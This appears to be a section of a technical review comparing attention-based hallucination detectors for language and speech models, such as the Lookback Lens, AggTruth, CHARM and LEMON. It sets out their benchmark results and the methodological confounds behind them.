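In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 photographs. In layers 20 to 27, where the model attends most to the image, real and invented objects drew similar amounts of attention, but the attended regions differed in content. When the researchers converted the vectors at those regions into words, a real suitcase produced fragments such as "suit" and "lug". When the model invented a cell phone, it had attended to a blurry patch of ground, and the vectors there did not convert to words for a phone.

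They then masked the image regions that received the most attention and had the model describe the image again. In about two thirds of cases the invented object disappeared, which suggests that the model had misread something ambiguous. In the rest, the object remained and the attention moved elsewhere, as when a model adds a microwave because kitchens usually have one. A detector that checked the content of the attended regions had an F1 of 0.79, compared with 0.68 for SVAR, which sums the attention to the image.

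In *When Looking Is Not Enough*, Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026) followed a single wrong answer through the layers of LLaVA-1.5. Asked whether a cricket bat was under the batter's body, the model wrongly answered yes. Attention to the image was high while this answer formed and peaked at the layer that produced it. Across a set of wrong answers, the layer with the most attention to the image favoured the correct answer only 7.7% of the time. Cao and colleagues selected cases in which the final answer was wrong, and many layers would already lean towards that answer, so the low figure is less striking than it looks.

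In *HALMES*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a pattern that contradicts the simple version of the lookback idea. Just before an invented object, models gave the image less attention in the early layers, but more in the middle and deep ones, than they did before a real object. They also gave less attention, on average, to each token of their own text. Invented objects tend to come late in the text, which could explain part of this last result, because the same total attention is then spread over more generated tokens.

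An earlier study, *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025), likewise found that vision-language models often attend to the right evidence and still answer incorrectly. Attention can still help detect errors, since Hu and colleagues found differences between layers that a classifier such as the Lookback Lens could use. But if a real and an invented claim produce the same ratios in every head, the classifier will give them the same score, whatever its coefficients.

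### Sound text with low ratios

Bar-Shalom and colleagues draw from the Lookback Lens the simple rule that a low ratio is a warning sign. Four kinds of sound text can also have a low ratio. In the examples that follow, the model has already written "The footbridge opened in 1974."

| Case | Next output | Expected attention | Correct label | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting phrase | It is also worth pointing out that | Mostly on nearby words | Supported, as it makes no claim | Parallel in image models |
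| Restatement | So the answer is 1974. | On "1974" in the answer | Supported | Mechanism only |
| Conclusion | By 2024 it had been open for 50 years. | On "1974" in the answer | Supported | One false alarm by another detector |
| Reasoning from a copy | 1974 is before 1980, so it opened before 1980. | On the copied sentence | Supported | Copying measured, ratios not |

A trained classifier doesn't have to follow the rule, and connecting phrases are the easiest exception for it to learn. They appear in many responses, and GPT-4o would rarely have marked them as unsupported. If they produce a recognizable pattern across the heads, the regression can learn that this pattern is harmless. Similarly, in Wang and colleagues' captions, the model's attention to the image was very low beyond the first two layers for words that didn't name objects. A detector that flagged every such word would be useless,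 and their detector avoids this by checking only words with enough attention to the image.

Restatements are harder to exempt from flagging, because a repeated "£2 million" can have the same low ratios as a repeated "1974". To tell them apart, a detector would have to trace each repeated detail back to where it first appeared.

Conclusions can also contain words that appear nowhere in the passage. In one of Ogasa and Arase's examples, an article says that the average monthly benefit for retired workers is rising by $59 to $1,907. The summary gives the new benefit as "$1,907, up from $1,848". The subtraction is correct, but their detector flagged it. That detector is attention-based but doesn't measure attention to the passage, so the example doesn't show that a lookback-ratio detector would make the same mistake.

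The correct label for a conclusion is sometimes disputed. Niu and colleagues' prompt for detecting errors allows information that follows from the source. In the revised RAGTruth labels, however, 17.5% of the newly marked spans were inferences stated as facts. The same detector would have a different false-alarm rate depending on whether annotators accept reasonable inferences or require strict deductions.

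### Reasoning that works from a copy

Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer. If they copy the relevant evidence first and then work from the copy, attention to the passage should be high during copying and low afterwards. A detector that treats low ratios as a warning could flag most of a sound argument.

Two papers give good evidence that models copy in this way. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) gave seven reasoning models arithmetic problems hidden in 8,000 to 64,000 tokens of text. All seven copied long stretches of the context into their reasoning, and copied more as the context grew. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) examined models that count items in a text by listing them. Just before a model wrote down an item, certain heads attended to that item in the source.

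Neither study calculated lookback ratios, and the averaging in the formula makes their behaviour hard to predict. Suppose a head puts 0.10 of its attention on a 400-token context and 0.90 on the model's own text. Its ratio is 0.05 after 200 generated tokens and 0.53 after 4,000, although the head still divides its attention in the same way. Long reasoning could therefore produce high ratios in heads that mostly ignore the context, and the detector might miss errors instead of raising false alarms. Chuang and colleagues capped responses at 256 tokens, so their classifier had no examples of such long outputs.

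Low attention during reasoning isn't always harmless either. Whitecross and Rahimi (2026), in *RecaLLM*, gave models a long list of keys and values and asked for the value that matched one key. Some prompts stated the key, and others made the model solve a maths problem to find it. All five models were much worse at finding the value after reasoning, although they usually solved the maths correctly. When it had to solve a maths problem first, Qwen2.5-7B gave the right value 23.0% of the time with short contexts and 7.5% with long ones.

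The main problem was copying. Even when Whitecross and Rahimi inserted the right key and the exact text before the value, the models often invented the value. They suspect that related words in the reasoning interfere with copying from the context. If so, a low ratio during copying would be a useful warning, but a low ratio in later steps would be little evidence of whether the copy was accurate. In their solution, which doesn't use attention, the model marks the start of a quotation, and the software then allows only tokens that continue an exact match in the prompt or in earlier output. Because the match can come from earlier output, a quotation can still repeat something the model invented.

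*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) reports a related problem in models that reason about images. Longer reasoning came with less attention to the image and more to the instructions, and the study links this shift to hallucination. Working from a description of an image may be riskier than working from copied text, because the description leaves out most of what the image contains, while a copy of a short passage can preserve every word.

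Other detectors have had trouble with reasoning models. In one comparison from *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (2025), a method based on token probabilities had AUROCs between 46.8 and 54.0 on three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On the ordinary Qwen2.5-14B, its AUROC was 73.9, or 72.4 when that model wrote out its reasoning. The difficulty may therefore come more from how developers train reasoning models than from step-by-step text itself. We can't tell from these figures whether the Lookback Lens would have the same problem.

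### True claims without support, and false passages

Two results can look like errors even though the detector worked correctly. The first is a flag on a true statement that the passage doesn't contain, such as a correct price for the footbridge. Niu and colleagues marked 1,928 of RAGTruth's 14,289 unsupported spans (13.5%) as possibly true. In question answering, the share was about 29%, so many correct flags there would annoy a user who cares only about truth.

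The detector can also pass a false statement that appears in the passage. If a misprint in the passage says that the footbridge opened in 1947 and the model repeats it, the answer is false but faithful to its source. "Supported" is therefore the correct label, and high lookback ratios would be appropriate.

Models readily repeat falsehoods from the texts they are given. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) planted false facts in texts and asked models about them. When the texts were 31 lines long, every attention-based model with at least 410 million parameters repeated the falsehood at least 94.6% of the time. The rate was similar when the models already knew the correct fact. Mamba models, which use recurrent layers instead of attention, gave their own answer in 20% to 68% of cases.

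## Later detectors that replace or extend the ratio

The lookback ratio reduces a head's attention at each step to a single number. One head may put its entire context attention of 0.6 on the date in the passage, and another may spread the same 0.6 over 400 passage tokens, but their ratios are identical. Most later detectors try to use some of the detail that the ratio discards. Many also change the classifier, the labels or the task, which makes it hard to tell what caused a higher score.

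### Other summaries of attention to the passage

AggTruth, the detector by Matys and colleagues, changes the least. It keeps the logistic regression, the eight-token windows and the single number per head per step, but it measures only attention to the passage and drops the comparison with the answer. It has four versions:

| Version | What it calculates for each head |
|---|---|
| Sum | The attention mass on the passage |
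| Entropy | How widely the head spreads its attention over the passage |
| Cosine similarity | How closely the head's weights on the passage match those of the other heads in its layer |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | How far the head's weights on the passage are from its layer's average |

The entropy version can distinguish the two heads that each have a mass of 0.6. It treats all attention outside the passage as one extra token, so that the weights still sum to 1. The entropy is about 1.0 bit for the head that focuses on the date and 6.2 bits for the head that spreads its attention evenly. The cosine version compares the heads in a layer with each other, because Matys and colleagues expected them to become more alike when the model has nothing clear to focus on.

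They compared the sum with a retrained Lookback Lens on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table shows AUROC multiplied by 100 for a task the detector had not trained on:

| Trained on → tested on | Lookback Lens, all heads | Sum, all heads | Sum, selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions → XSum | 64.3 | 58.2 | 67.0 |
| Questions → CNN/DM | 68.1 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| Summaries → HotpotQA | 52.3 | 72.2 | 72.4 |
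| Summaries → Natural Questions | 52.1 | 66.0 | 66.0 |

The sum's lead of about three points on summaries depends on selecting heads. With all heads, it is six points behind on XSum and less than two points ahead on CNN/DM. The Lookback Lens was used without head selection, so this part of the comparison favours AggTruth.

AggTruth's lead of 14 to 20 points on questions doesn't depend on selection, but it may not come from the sum alone. AggTruth also leaves out the instructions, shifts the token alignment and adds a feature for the passage's share of the text. In addition, the retrained Lookback Lens did much worse in this comparison than in the original test by Chuang and colleagues.

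For Llama-2, the entropy version did slightly better than the sum on questions, with 74.2 and 67.4. The best version varied between models, and Matys and colleagues recommend the sum as the default because it is the fastest and most stable. How a head distributes its attention within the passage apparently adds only a little information beyond the total amount.

### Smooth and jagged attention

In *Detecting Contextual Hallucinations in Large Language Models with Frequency-Aware Attention*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat a head's attention weights at one step as a signal, like a short sound recording. They hypothesize that the signal is smooth when the passage supports the next token and jagged when it doesn't. They describe this as variation during generation, but the formula measures variation from one token of the text to the next within a single step, not between steps.

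The simplest of the three filters adds each weight's two neighbours and subtracts twice the weight itself. If a head gives four neighbouring tokens weights of 0.1 each, the filter gives 0 for both middle tokens. If the weights are 0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0, the total is still 0.4, but the filter gives 0.4 and −0.4. The feature is the square root of the sum of the squared filter values, which is 0 in the first case and 0.57 in the second. The other two filters use Fourier and wavelet transforms to isolate rapid changes.

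Each head gets one such number for the context and another for the answer so far, and a linear classifier combines them. These are the AUROCs, averaged over RAGTruth's three tasks and a second benchmark, HalluRAG:

| Model | Lookback Lens | Fourier | Wavelet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 78.7 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| Llama 13B | 80.3 | 82.0 | 81.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 84.8 | 85.3 | 86.0 |

The best filter scored one to two points higher than the Lookback Lens on average. The largest gain was on the 13B model's summaries, where the Fourier version scored 73.6 and the Lookback Lens 67.0. On Mistral's answers to questions, the Lookback Lens scored slightly higher than both.

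Jaggedness probably doesn't explain the gains. Doubling every attention weight also doubles the feature, so it partly measures how much attention the context and the answer get, as the lookback ratio does. A copying head that works properly also produces a very jagged signal. If it puts 0.6 on "1974" and almost nothing on the neighbouring tokens, the filter gives a much larger value than for an even spread, although the date is supported. The classifier can learn to treat such a head differently, but then a general link between jaggedness and unsupported claims doesn't explain the gains. A useful control would be a linear classifier that gets the two averages in the lookback formula as separate features, because it would have as many numbers per head as the frequency detector.

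### How the answer's tokens attend to each other

Ogasa and Arase measure attention within the answer and calculate three features for each token in every head:

- **Average incoming attention** is how much attention the token gets from later tokens. They multiply each weight by the position of the token that gives it, to offset the thinning of attention as the text grows.
- **Incoming entropy** is high if many later tokens attend to the token and low if only a few do.
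- **Outgoing entropy** is high if the token spreads its own attention widely.

The first feature is based on the idea that an unreliable token may get little attention while the model writes the rest of the answer. The detector therefore needs the rest of the answer and, unlike the Lookback Lens, can't judge a token as the model writes it.

With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reader model, the three features gave F1 scores of 56.3 on questions, 55.3 on data-to-text and 42.7 on summaries. The Lookback Lens had nearly failed on the last two tasks because it labelled almost everything as supported. Average incoming attention alone scored 54.2 on data-to-text and 40.5 on summaries, so the two entropies add little on those two tasks.

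The classifiers in this comparison differ as much as the features do. Ogasa and Arase feed their features to a small transformer followed by a conditional random field. The conditional random field scores whole sequences of labels, so it can learn that unsupported tokens come in runs. They tried up to 200 combinations of settings for this classifier. The Lookback Lens used its original logistic regression, which judges each window separately. When Itkin gave lookback ratios to a recurrent network instead, AUROC on RAGTruth rose by 11 to 12 points.

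Ogasa and Arase also report in footnotes that replacing the conditional random field with a linear layer made their detector worse, and that adding lookback ratios to their features didn't improve it. The second result suggests that their features already contain whatever the ratios would contribute. But they don't report a run with the ratios alone in the larger classifier, which would separate the effect of the new features from that of the classifier.

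### The ties between answer and prompt

TOHA, by Bazarova and colleagues, treats tokens as points and defines the distance between two tokens as 1 minus the attention weight between them. For each head, it finds the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every answer token to the prompt, either directly or through other answer tokens. A large total means that the answer is only loosely connected to the prompt.

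Suppose an answer has two tokens. The first puts a weight of 0.7 on a passage token, so its link to the prompt has length 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The second puts at most 0.1 on any prompt token but 0.6 on the first answer token, so its shortest link goes to that token and has length 0.4. The total length is 0.7, or 0.35 per token. If the first token's largest weight on the prompt were only 0.2, the total would be 1.2, or 0.6 per token.

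This measure depends on strong individual links, where a link's distance is 1 minus its attention weight. If a head puts 0.6 of its attention on one passage token, that link has a distance of 0.4. If it spreads the same 0.6 over 400 tokens, each link has a distance of almost 1. Strong attention to the first token of the prompt also creates a short link, so attention sinks can make an answer look well grounded under this measure too.

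TOHA uses only about 100 labelled responses to choose at most ten heads, then averages those heads' totals without training a classifier. On five datasets with passages, its AUROC ranged from 60 to 96 for Mistral-7B and from 56 to 90 for Llama-2-7B. Bazarova and colleagues compared it with eight other detectors, but not with the Lookback Lens.

Jalilifard and colleagues look for bottlenecks in similar graphs using Forman–Ricci curvature, which in its basic form is low for a link whose two ends have many other links. They report consistent improvements over earlier attention-based detectors on two benchmarks.

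### The largest attention sinks

SinkProbe, by Binkowski and colleagues, ignores which part of the text a token belongs to and keeps only the *k* largest sink scores in each head. A logistic regression then classifies the whole response. With ten scores per head, Llama-3.2-3B gives 6,720 features, but a version of the regression designed to use few features kept only 38 to 228 of them on the four datasets.

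Binkowski and colleagues tested SinkProbe, the Lookback Lens and the topological measure behind TOHA on four models and seven datasets, using the same kind of classifier and the same data splits for each. SinkProbe did best in 23 of the 28 model-dataset pairs, but its average lead over the Lookback Lens was only about 1.2 AUROC points. The Lookback Lens was ahead in three pairs and within three points in all but two of the others. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, SinkProbe and the Lookback Lens were level on average. Over all 28 pairs, the topological measure and the Lookback Lens had averages within a tenth of a point of each other, but this version of the measure used all attention heads instead of the few that TOHA selects.

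Even the 1.2-point lead may slightly overstate SinkProbe's advantage. Binkowski and colleagues tried nine values of *k* and reported the best one for each case, while the Lookback Lens has no such setting. The lookback formula they print also divides by the length of the finished response. If they ran it that way, their baseline differed slightly from the original ratio.

### A network that can reproduce the ratio

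CHARM, by Frasca and colleagues, uses a graph neural network to learn how to summarize attention. Each token is a node, and each attention link carries the weights from all heads. A marker on each link shows whether it leads to the prompt or to the answer. The network updates a token's vector by combining messages from the tokens it attends to. After several rounds of updates, the network scores every token.

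Frasca and colleagues prove that one round is enough to approximate lookback ratios as closely as desired if the texts have a maximum length. The network can add up the weights on the prompt and on the answer separately, divide each total by the number of tokens, and compute the ratio. In this sense, CHARM includes the Lookback Lens as a special case.

The proof shows what the network could calculate, but training may not find that solution. The proof also applies only to a graph that keeps every link. In the main experiments, Frasca and colleagues set attention weights of 0.05 or less to zero to save memory. A head that spreads 0.6 of its attention evenly over 400 context tokens gives each 0.0015, so all its attention to the context is lost.

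In their stricter test on Chuang and colleagues' data, the AUROCs for single tokens were:

| Trained on → tested on | Lookback Lens, tuned | CHARM |
|---|---|---|
| Questions → questions | 71.9 | 74.8 |
| Summaries → summaries | 74.4 | 75.4 |
| Questions → summaries | 68.6 | 64.1 |
| Summaries → questions | 62.0 | 65.5 |

CHARM leads by one to three points on the task it was trained on. When trained on questions and tested on summaries, it trails the simple detector by 4.5 points, even though it can in theory reproduce that detector. A more flexible model can also learn more patterns that hold only for its training task.

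CHARM performed almost as well without its weak links. When Frasca and colleagues kept only links with weights above 0.5, the average graph shrank from almost 200,000 links to about 1,100, and the area under the precision–recall curve on questions fell from 40.1 to 38.4, still above the tuned Lookback Lens's 34.3. CHARM therefore gets most of the information it uses from a small share of very strong links, whereas the lookback ratio averages over every token.

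### A detector for models it hasn't trained on

All these classifiers, like the Lookback Lens, need labelled responses from the model they monitor. LEMON, a graph network by Bar-Shalom and colleagues, works on new models without labelled responses from them, even though heads at the same position may play different roles in different models. The better of its two versions applies the same small network to every head and averages the results over all heads and layers, so the order of the heads doesn't affect its score. This version can learn what suspicious attention looks like in any head, but not that a particular head, such as head 13 in layer 30, matters.

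In the RAGTruth test that held out one of six models at a time, LEMON's average AUROC was 69.4, compared with 51.5 for the Lookback Lens and 57.1 for the Lookback Lens with matched heads. CHARM, which doesn't account for the order of heads, scored 48.1. The margins are large because the other detectors weren't designed for this task. These results don't show that LEMON would do better on a model that has labelled responses.

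LEMON also uses the probability that the model gave each token. With attention alone, it scored 65.6, still more than eight points above the matched Lookback Lens. A version with only the probabilities and no attention graph scored 64.5, while a simpler detector based on token probabilities scored 59.8. That difference of about five points seems to come from a larger network that can combine information across tokens.

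The labels may also affect the results. Bar-Shalom and colleagues checked 90 of the responses that Qwen2.5-32B had labelled and found that its main fault was marking supported statements as errors. For example, it marked a restaurant's location in Santa Barbara as unsupported although the record named the city. LEMON averaged 73.0 on the three models with human labels and 65.8 on the three with Qwen's labels. Noisy labels could explain some of this gap, but two of the human-labelled models belong to the Llama 2 family, so LEMON had trained on a close relative whenever it was tested on one of them.

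LEMON evaluates each part of an answer using only that part and the text before it, so it can stop a response midway. Monitoring slowed generation by no more than 8% in the one example Bar-Shalom and colleagues timed.

### What the ratio measures without a passage

Most of the datasets in Binkowski and colleagues' comparison supply no passage. Two contain maths problems, and at least three contain general-knowledge questions that the model answers from memory. Binkowski and colleagues describe SQuADv2 as reading comprehension, but 76% to 82% of the four models' answers to it were wrong, which would be surprising if the models had the passages. The labels come from comparing each answer with a reference answer, so the task is to separate right answers from wrong ones. The Lookback Lens does this with AUROCs between 74 and 88.

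A maths problem is much like a passage, because it states the numbers the model has to use. If the heads give little attention to one of those numbers, the calculation may well go wrong. For a trivia question, the ratio may instead reflect how the heads retrieve stored facts.

LEMON provides evidence that the two kinds of error have something in common. After training only on RAGTruth, it scored 67.7 on answers that ten other models gave without a passage, close to its 69.4 on RAGTruth. Token probabilities alone scored 53.8. This may be because LEMON detects guessing. A model's attention could be similar when it guesses a bridge's price because the passage doesn't give it and when it guesses a date because it never learned it. The test sets were small, with 53 to 100 answers per model, and LEMON also uses token probabilities, so it's uncertain how much of this applies to lookback ratios.

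If the explanation is right, this kind of detector would probably miss a confident answer that contradicts the passage, and it could flag a hesitant answer that the passage supports.

In Frasca and colleagues' tests, adding hidden states to CHARM's attention features lowered its AUROC from 74.8 to 72.2 on questions with documents and from 75.4 to 70.9 on summaries. On tasks without a passage, adding them raised it from 76.5 to 80.8 for maths problems and from 70.4 to 77.8 for a test of gender bias in interpreting pronouns, but made little difference for questions about films. Attention seems to contain most of the available information when there is a passage, and less of it for some tasks without one.

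### A version for speech

*Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (Waldendorf, Hasan and Tsymbalov, 2026) adapts the ratio to models that transcribe or translate recordings. Its AudioRatio divides a head's attention mass on the audio by its combined mass on the audio and the text written so far. It sums attention instead of averaging it per token, and it leaves out the written instructions. A logistic regression takes each head's AudioRatio, averaged over the whole output, as input. Some versions add three other features.

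On recordings of parliamentary speeches, AudioRatio achieved an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.67 for the model Voxtral-3B, compared with 0.44 for the best method that didn't use attention. On noisy telephone calls, it did worse than simple uncertainty measures for Qwen-2-Audio. It flagged 67% of the outputs, although only about 21% contained hallucinations. Using about 100 attention heads instead of all of them improved its results on unfamiliar recordings.

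In one example, a head's attention collapses onto the start of the recording while the model invents text. AudioRatio still counts this as attention to the audio, much as the lookback ratio counts attention to the first token of a prompt. One of the additional features, AudioConsistency, is meant to detect this collapse by comparing attention at consecutive steps.

### Better features or larger classifiers?

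The fairest tests of a new feature keep the simple classifier and the labels the same. In those tests, frequency features and sink scores gain one or two points on average over the Lookback Lens, and the topological measure gains nothing. AggTruth is the exception, with a large lead on questions, but excluding the instructions may explain that lead just as well as the new feature does.

Classifiers that combine information from several tokens have produced larger gains, most clearly in Itkin's experiment, where the lookback ratios stayed the same. The benefit seems to come from using neighbouring tokens, since a larger network isn't enough by itself. When Frasca and colleagues removed the links between tokens from CHARM and tuned the remaining network, it scored 70.8 on summaries, below the tuned Lookback Lens.

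The choice of data matters more than either. In Qi and colleagues' tests, the Lookback Lens scored from 67.0 to 91.5, depending on the model and task. A detector's score can also drop sharply when another team tests it. Sun and colleagues reported an AUROC of 73.3 for ReDeEP on Llama-2-7B's RAGTruth responses, while Qi and colleagues measured 63.6, 39.6 and 57.6 on the three RAGTruth tasks for their 7B Llama model. The two teams may have scored different units of text, but gaps this large make it unsafe to rank detectors by scores from separate papers.

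Frasca and colleagues tuned only the penalty strength in the Lookback Lens's logistic regression, which raised its AUROC by 1.1 points on questions and 2.5 on summaries. Most of the new features improved on a Lookback Lens with default settings by about the same amount.
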